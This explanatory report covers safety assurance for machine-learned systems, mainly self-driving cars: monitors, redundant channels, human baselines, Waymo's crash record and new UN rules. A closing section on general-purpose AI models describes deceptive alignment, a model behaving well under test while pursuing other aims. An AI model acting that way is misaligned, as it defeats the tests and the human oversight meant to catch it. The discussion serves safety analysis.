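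Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. In these templates, a monitor consists of three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In their car example, the guards might check that the car is on a suitable road, that the lidar is working and that the car can still stop. The developers also have to justify the combination of guards. For example, a guard on behaviour is of little use if the guard on health fails to detect that mud covers the lidar.

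Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, explain why a monitor should check for danger instead of error. A network might accurately locate lane markings that roadworks have made obsolete, and so guide a car into the wrong lane. A learned collision-avoidance system might turn an aircraft left, which would normally avoid the other aircraft, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right. A monitor that checked only for inaccurate outputs would miss both dangers. Smith and colleagues expect developers to prevent foreseeable problems mainly through better data and training, but to rely more on detecting unexpected problems and recovering from them during operation.

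### Splitting an integrity level between two channels

ISO 26262 lets designers divide a safety requirement between redundant parts of a system, called channels. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or into one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. They can also keep one channel at ASIL D, while the other needs only ordinary quality management. This last option is attractive for a network with a conventional monitor because developers then don't have to show that the network meets ASIL D.

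The channels must be sufficiently independent. Suppose a camera network and a lidar program each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the car hits something only if both miss it. How often this happens depends on how their misses are related:

| Relationship between the misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Independent in any given weather, but both are worse in fog | About 1 in 40,000 |
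| One tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Every miss has a shared cause | 1 in 1,000 |

In the second row, fog occurs in 1% of encounters. Each channel misses 1 obstacle in 20 in fog and 1 in 2,000 otherwise, which still averages about 1 in 1,000. The chance that both miss is:

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

Two channels that share no parts, code or training data can still miss together 25 times as often as they would if they were independent, just because both are worse at the same time. In the third row, the shared cause adds 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, to the rate of joint misses, and further improvements to either channel would hardly help unless they removed that cause.

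Using different technologies for a machine-learned component and its monitor makes them less likely to fail together, but does not guarantee that their failures are independent. Testing to show a joint failure rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million encounters without a joint failure. Designers therefore need an engineering argument for each possible shared cause of failure, including the weather, the power supply, the computer and the people who wrote both specifications.

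Some proposals for redundancy inside a network make this argument harder. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) suggest giving each type of sensor its own part of a network and combining the results in a shared representation. They compare this with the independent channels of ISO 26262. The design might well cope better with a failed camera, but a fault in the shared representation could affect the data from every sensor at once. They present a concept without test results and leave the verification of independence for later. Their design could count as one channel, but counting it as two would be hard to justify.

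### What monitors cannot do

The stopping-distance program works because it needs only a distance and a speed. When the network's task is perception, the monitor may need perception too. To tell whether the network's "no pedestrian" output is wrong, a monitor has to detect the pedestrian itself. Conventional code that could do this reliably could replace the network. If the monitor uses a second network, as SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images does, that network needs its own safety case.

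A simpler monitor can sometimes avoid the problem by checking only whether anything solid is in the way, as the programmed lidar brake does. This check doesn't help when a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

The fallback must also be safe in the situation where the monitor uses it. For ACAS Xu, no single piece of advice is always safe. Suppressing the turn would have helped the aircraft that was already moving clear of the intruder, but would cause a collision in a head-on encounter. A monitor would have to determine which advice was better, and if it could do that, the network would be unnecessary. The hybrid design solves this by storing the table's advice for those situations, which is possible only because a table exists.

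A monitor that runs less often has to intervene earlier, and so intervenes more often when there is no danger. If the monitor in the braking example ran once a second instead of ten times a second, the car would need about 59 metres of clear road instead of 32 before the program could leave the network in control.

Needless interventions can cancel much of a monitor's benefit. Suppose a network would cause a collision once in 100,000 hours, and a monitor prevents all of these collisions but also brakes hard without cause once in 100 hours. That is 1,000 needless stops for each collision prevented. If 1 needless stop in 2,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes one collision every 200,000 hours, which cancels half its benefit. At 1 in 500, it would cause twice as many collisions as it prevents, though they might be less severe. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore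 a system. Christensen and colleagues note that the collision-avoidance system now in airliners often alerts pilots unnecessarily, which adds to their workload.

### When the monitor can carry the whole safety claim

Conventional assurance of a monitor can support the whole safety claim if engineers can:

- define every dangerous situation in terms of quantities the monitor can measure without the network
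- show that the monitor acts while the fallback can still prevent harm
- show that the fallback is safe wherever the monitor might use it
- keep the harm from needless interventions acceptably low

Even then, the evidence needed for the monitor may depend on how often the network needs correcting. Suppose a car is allowed at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the network needs correcting once in 1,000 hours, the monitor can fail at most once in 10,000 corrections, but if the network needs correcting once in 10 hours, that limit tightens to once in a million. Engineers can either assume the worst about the network, as the braking example does, or measure how often it needs correcting. The measurement is feasible because the rate is modest. About 3,000 hours without a correction would support a claim of less than one correction in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, as long as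 conditions stay the same.

The table applies these conditions to several tasks.

| Task of the network | Conventional monitor and fallback | Can the monitor carry the whole claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a car's speed behind stationary obstacles | Check the stopping distance by lidar, then brake | Yes, if the lidar and brakes are reliable enough |
| Reproduce a table of collision-avoidance advice | Look up known mistakes, then use the table | Yes for agreement with the table, but the table needs its own safety argument |
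| Choose a path through moving traffic | Predict collisions, then brake | Only as far as the predictions about other drivers hold |
| Recognise a child who may run into the road | None that can tell a child from a bin | No |
| Recognise skin cancer in a photograph | None that can tell a missed tumour from healthy skin | No |

For the tasks in the last two rows, the safety claim needs evidence about the network's own failure rate.

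## When is human performance a better comparison than conventional software?

There is no conventional program to compare with a network that recognises a child about to run into the road, or a tumour in a photograph. But people do both jobs, and researchers can sometimes measure the human error rate. A carmaker or hospital that replaces a person with a network can therefore ask whether fewer people come to harm.

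### Three rules for what is acceptable

Under the most permissive rule, a "positive risk balance", automated cars should cause less harm on average than human drivers. A stricter rule compares the car with a careful and competent driver. The third rule is ALARP, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people in a billion miles. Drunk, exhausted or distracted drivers cover a tenth of those miles but cause 40 of the injuries. Everyone else causes 60 injuries in 900 million miles, or about 67 per billion. A self-driving car that injures 80 people per billion miles is better than the average driver but worse than a careful one. An improved version that injures 60 is better than both, but it still fails ALARP if a cheap extra sensor would cut the figure to 40.

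Judging an automated car against a human driver can also excuse collisions that the car could avoid. A careful driver who takes a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h. An automated braking system that responds in a fifth of a second and brakes slightly harder needs about 15 metres. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead, the careful driver hits them, but the automated car can stop in time.

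The argument for the permissive rule is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the driverless taxi company's public record of its crashes, cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo benefits from that conclusion, which depends on the early cars actually being safer than human drivers.

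### Two criteria in one safety argument

In 2021, Kläs and colleagues proposed that a safety case should argue separately that a component meets a fixed safety target and that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They considered ALARP insufficient because the best that anyone can reasonably do may still be too dangerous. A good traffic sign recogniser might misread 1 stop sign in 200, and a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way. A target alone is also insufficient, because a team could meet it and then ignore cheap improvements.

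Their example is a mobile robot that carries goods around a workplace. Forklift operators watch people's movements, eye contact and hand signals to judge whether someone is giving way. A network would make that judgement for the robot, and its most dangerous error would be to detect a signal that nobody gave. The argument splits near the top into two claims, and each phase of the work supports one or both:

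| Phase | "The network meets its target" | "The risk is as low as reasonably practicable" |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the highest acceptable rate of false signals, and where it applies | Guides the later work |
| Construction | No evidence | The team keeps trying designs while they bring reasonable improvements |
| Analysis | No evidence | The team looks for weaknesses and corrects them |
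| Testing | New data show that the network meets the target, with a stated confidence | No evidence |
| Operation | The owner checks that conditions still match the tests | The owner collects data for improvements and handles uncertain cases safely |

The target can come from a positive risk balance. If operators misread 1 gesture in 50,000, the network has to do at least as well. Demonstrating this with 99.99% confidence, the level Kläs and colleagues give as an example, would take about 460,000 tests without a false signal.

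Keeping the claims separate stops a team from presenting its effort as proof of a good result. The rule for when to stop improving is weaker. A team that never thinks of collecting images of wheelchair users may run out of other improvements and conclude that it has done enough. Kläs and colleagues accept that critics could question how much is known about which measures work best. The target is also hard to use in practice, because few workplaces are likely to record how often their forklift operators misread a gesture.

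### How many miles would prove a car safer?

Countries record how often drivers kill people. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, to calculate how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive for a comparison. The fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than human drivers'. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If the fleet's rate was similar to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

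"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone before putting them on sale. That is still true for deaths, but injuries are far more common, so developers can compare a commercial fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers much sooner.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

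| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, reports an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles.

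The size of the reduction varies a great deal with the type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

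Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the expected injury crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. Their share is larger because other types of crash have fallen further, not because rear-end collisions have become more frequent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the 88 crashes include cases where another driver ran into its car.

### How fair is the human benchmark?

Waymo takes human crash rates from police reports and traffic data for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These choices have a large effect, because the human injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one.

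Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This national estimate may not fit each city, but without the correction the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest vehicles. Nobody has a local rate for sober, attentive drivers, because that would require knowing how many miles they drive. Waymo's reductions are large enough to easily beat a benchmark like the one in the invented example above, where careful drivers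 had two thirds of the average injury rate.

The comparison has other limits. It covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Waymo's researchers did much of the work, although the methods have been peer reviewed and anyone can download the data.

Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely be convincing evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

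### What the record cannot show about one network

Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its service as a whole injures fewer people on these streets than human drivers do. The service includes several kinds of sensor, many pieces of software, and staff who remotely give the car information in confusing situations. We cannot tell from the seven pedestrian crashes how many people a camera network missed but another sensor detected.

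Suppose one car's network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but a lidar brake catches 99 out of 100 of those misses. Another car has no lidar, and its network misses 1 in 100,000. Both cars fail to detect the same share of pedestrians, although the first network misses 100 times as many as the second. A carmaker that bought the first network and left out the lidar could not have learned about this difference from the first car's excellent record.

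The record also combines many versions of the software. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles, so if the latest version had driven only that far, having no such crashes would be weak evidence that it is safe. Waymo therefore decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, using a safety case and tests against set criteria, and uses the crash record only afterwards to check whether this process works. One of its pre-release benchmarks is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, which is closer to a careful driver than the human average is.

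The vehicle's crash record would be more direct evidence about an "end-to-end" system, in which learning covers the whole path from sensors to driving decisions. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) develop a safety case template for such a system in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, because no standards have yet been validated for the technology. They divide the argument into requirements, testing and operation, then look in each phase for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. A crash record would still describe only the versions of the system that were in use when it was collected.

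### What the law uses as its yardstick

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules relied on a safety case instead of setting a single performance figure.

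The rules come in two forms. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. In those countries, the vehicle approval authority reviews the safety case. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries including the United States and China can adopt. Both require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report serious events after the cars enter service.

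The binding version is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Nobody has settled what a "competent and careful" driver can do. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, and no method would be preferred. They could model a reference driver or describe good driving behaviour. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by Lexploria, combines the idea with numerical limits. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. For some conditions without a numerical limit, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

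Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the acceptance rules. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. After the UN vote, the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* still listed secondary legislation and guidance among the remaining work.

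The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, the national road safety regulator asked for comments on topics for voluntary guidance, including safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs gives the deadline as July 2027.

### Do averages hide new dangers?

Automated cars can injure fewer people overall than human drivers do, but more people in a particular group. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians in a city each year, 2 of them in wheelchairs. Automated cars driving the same distance injure 40, 10 of them in wheelchairs. The average risk to pedestrians has fallen by 60%, but the risk to wheelchair users is five times as high.

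Some new failures do not appear in injury figures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. No child had been hurt, so crash statistics did not reveal the problem. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a software fault can affect every car in the fleet.

Human and machine driving can be compared separately for different groups of road users. Waymo's figures show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, so its cars have not protected their passengers at the expense of those groups. But police data rarely distinguish the groups needed for finer comparisons. ALARP handles the school bus problem better, because it requires the company to correct a known danger however good the average is.

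### Can a human baseline give requirements for a component?

Another objection is that engineers cannot build a network to the requirement "drive better than a person". A driver's crash rate combines the effects of seeing, deciding and braking, and it doesn't count the times a driver overlooks someone at first but looks again in time to avoid a crash.

Engineers can use human crash data to derive a safety target for the whole car. Waymo's benchmark implies one pedestrian injury crash in about 2.9 million miles of human driving. If, hypothetically, someone steps into a car's path once every 2,000 miles, human drivers injure a pedestrian in about 1 in 1,460 of these encounters. A car that has to be ten times safer may injure a pedestrian in no more than 1 in 14,600. The share of this risk that engineers can allow for the detector depends on the car's other sensors, its brakes and whether their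 failures are linked. They cannot determine that share from human data, so they still need the conventional work of dividing a safety target among components.

Reading scans is an easier case, because a radiologist and a network can do the same task on the same images. If radiologists find 850 of 1,000 tumours, a hospital can require the network to find at least 850, with no more false alarms than the radiologists. This requirement applies to the component itself, but a network could meet it and still fail in new ways. For example, it might find 870 tumours but miss 10 large ones that any radiologist would notice. The hospital therefore has to examine which tumours the network misses, and ALARP may require it to have a person read the scans as well.

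### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can write software, draft a contract and answer a medical question. No conventional program or single human job covers all three. Even for the medical question, the right comparison is unclear, because without the model one patient would see a doctor, another would search the web, and a third would do nothing.

Developers began to propose safety cases for these models in 2024, mostly with catastrophic risks in mind. Many of the proposals compare the model's abilities with a dangerous threshold, such as being able to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Researchers can test this by giving some volunteers the model and others only the internet, so the baseline is what people can do without the model. Other proposals rely on the claim that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it.

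Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such cases concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers also test their products, but their safety argument relies on decisions made throughout design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to work the same way, identifying hazards, assessing risks and setting an acceptable level of risk from the start of development.

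Their objection is especially strong for deceptive alignment, a hazard in their case study in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing other aims. Good test results are weak evidence against this hazard because a deceptively aligned model would produce them too. But starting from hazards does not supply a baseline by itself, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

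A model can be compared with human performance when its use is narrow. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can check how often it leaves out an allergy, and compare that with the staff who wrote the summaries before. When the concern is that a model could help someone carry out an attack with weapons, the comparison has to be with the risk that would exist without the model. That risk is much harder to estimate than the rate of car crashes, because such attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate.
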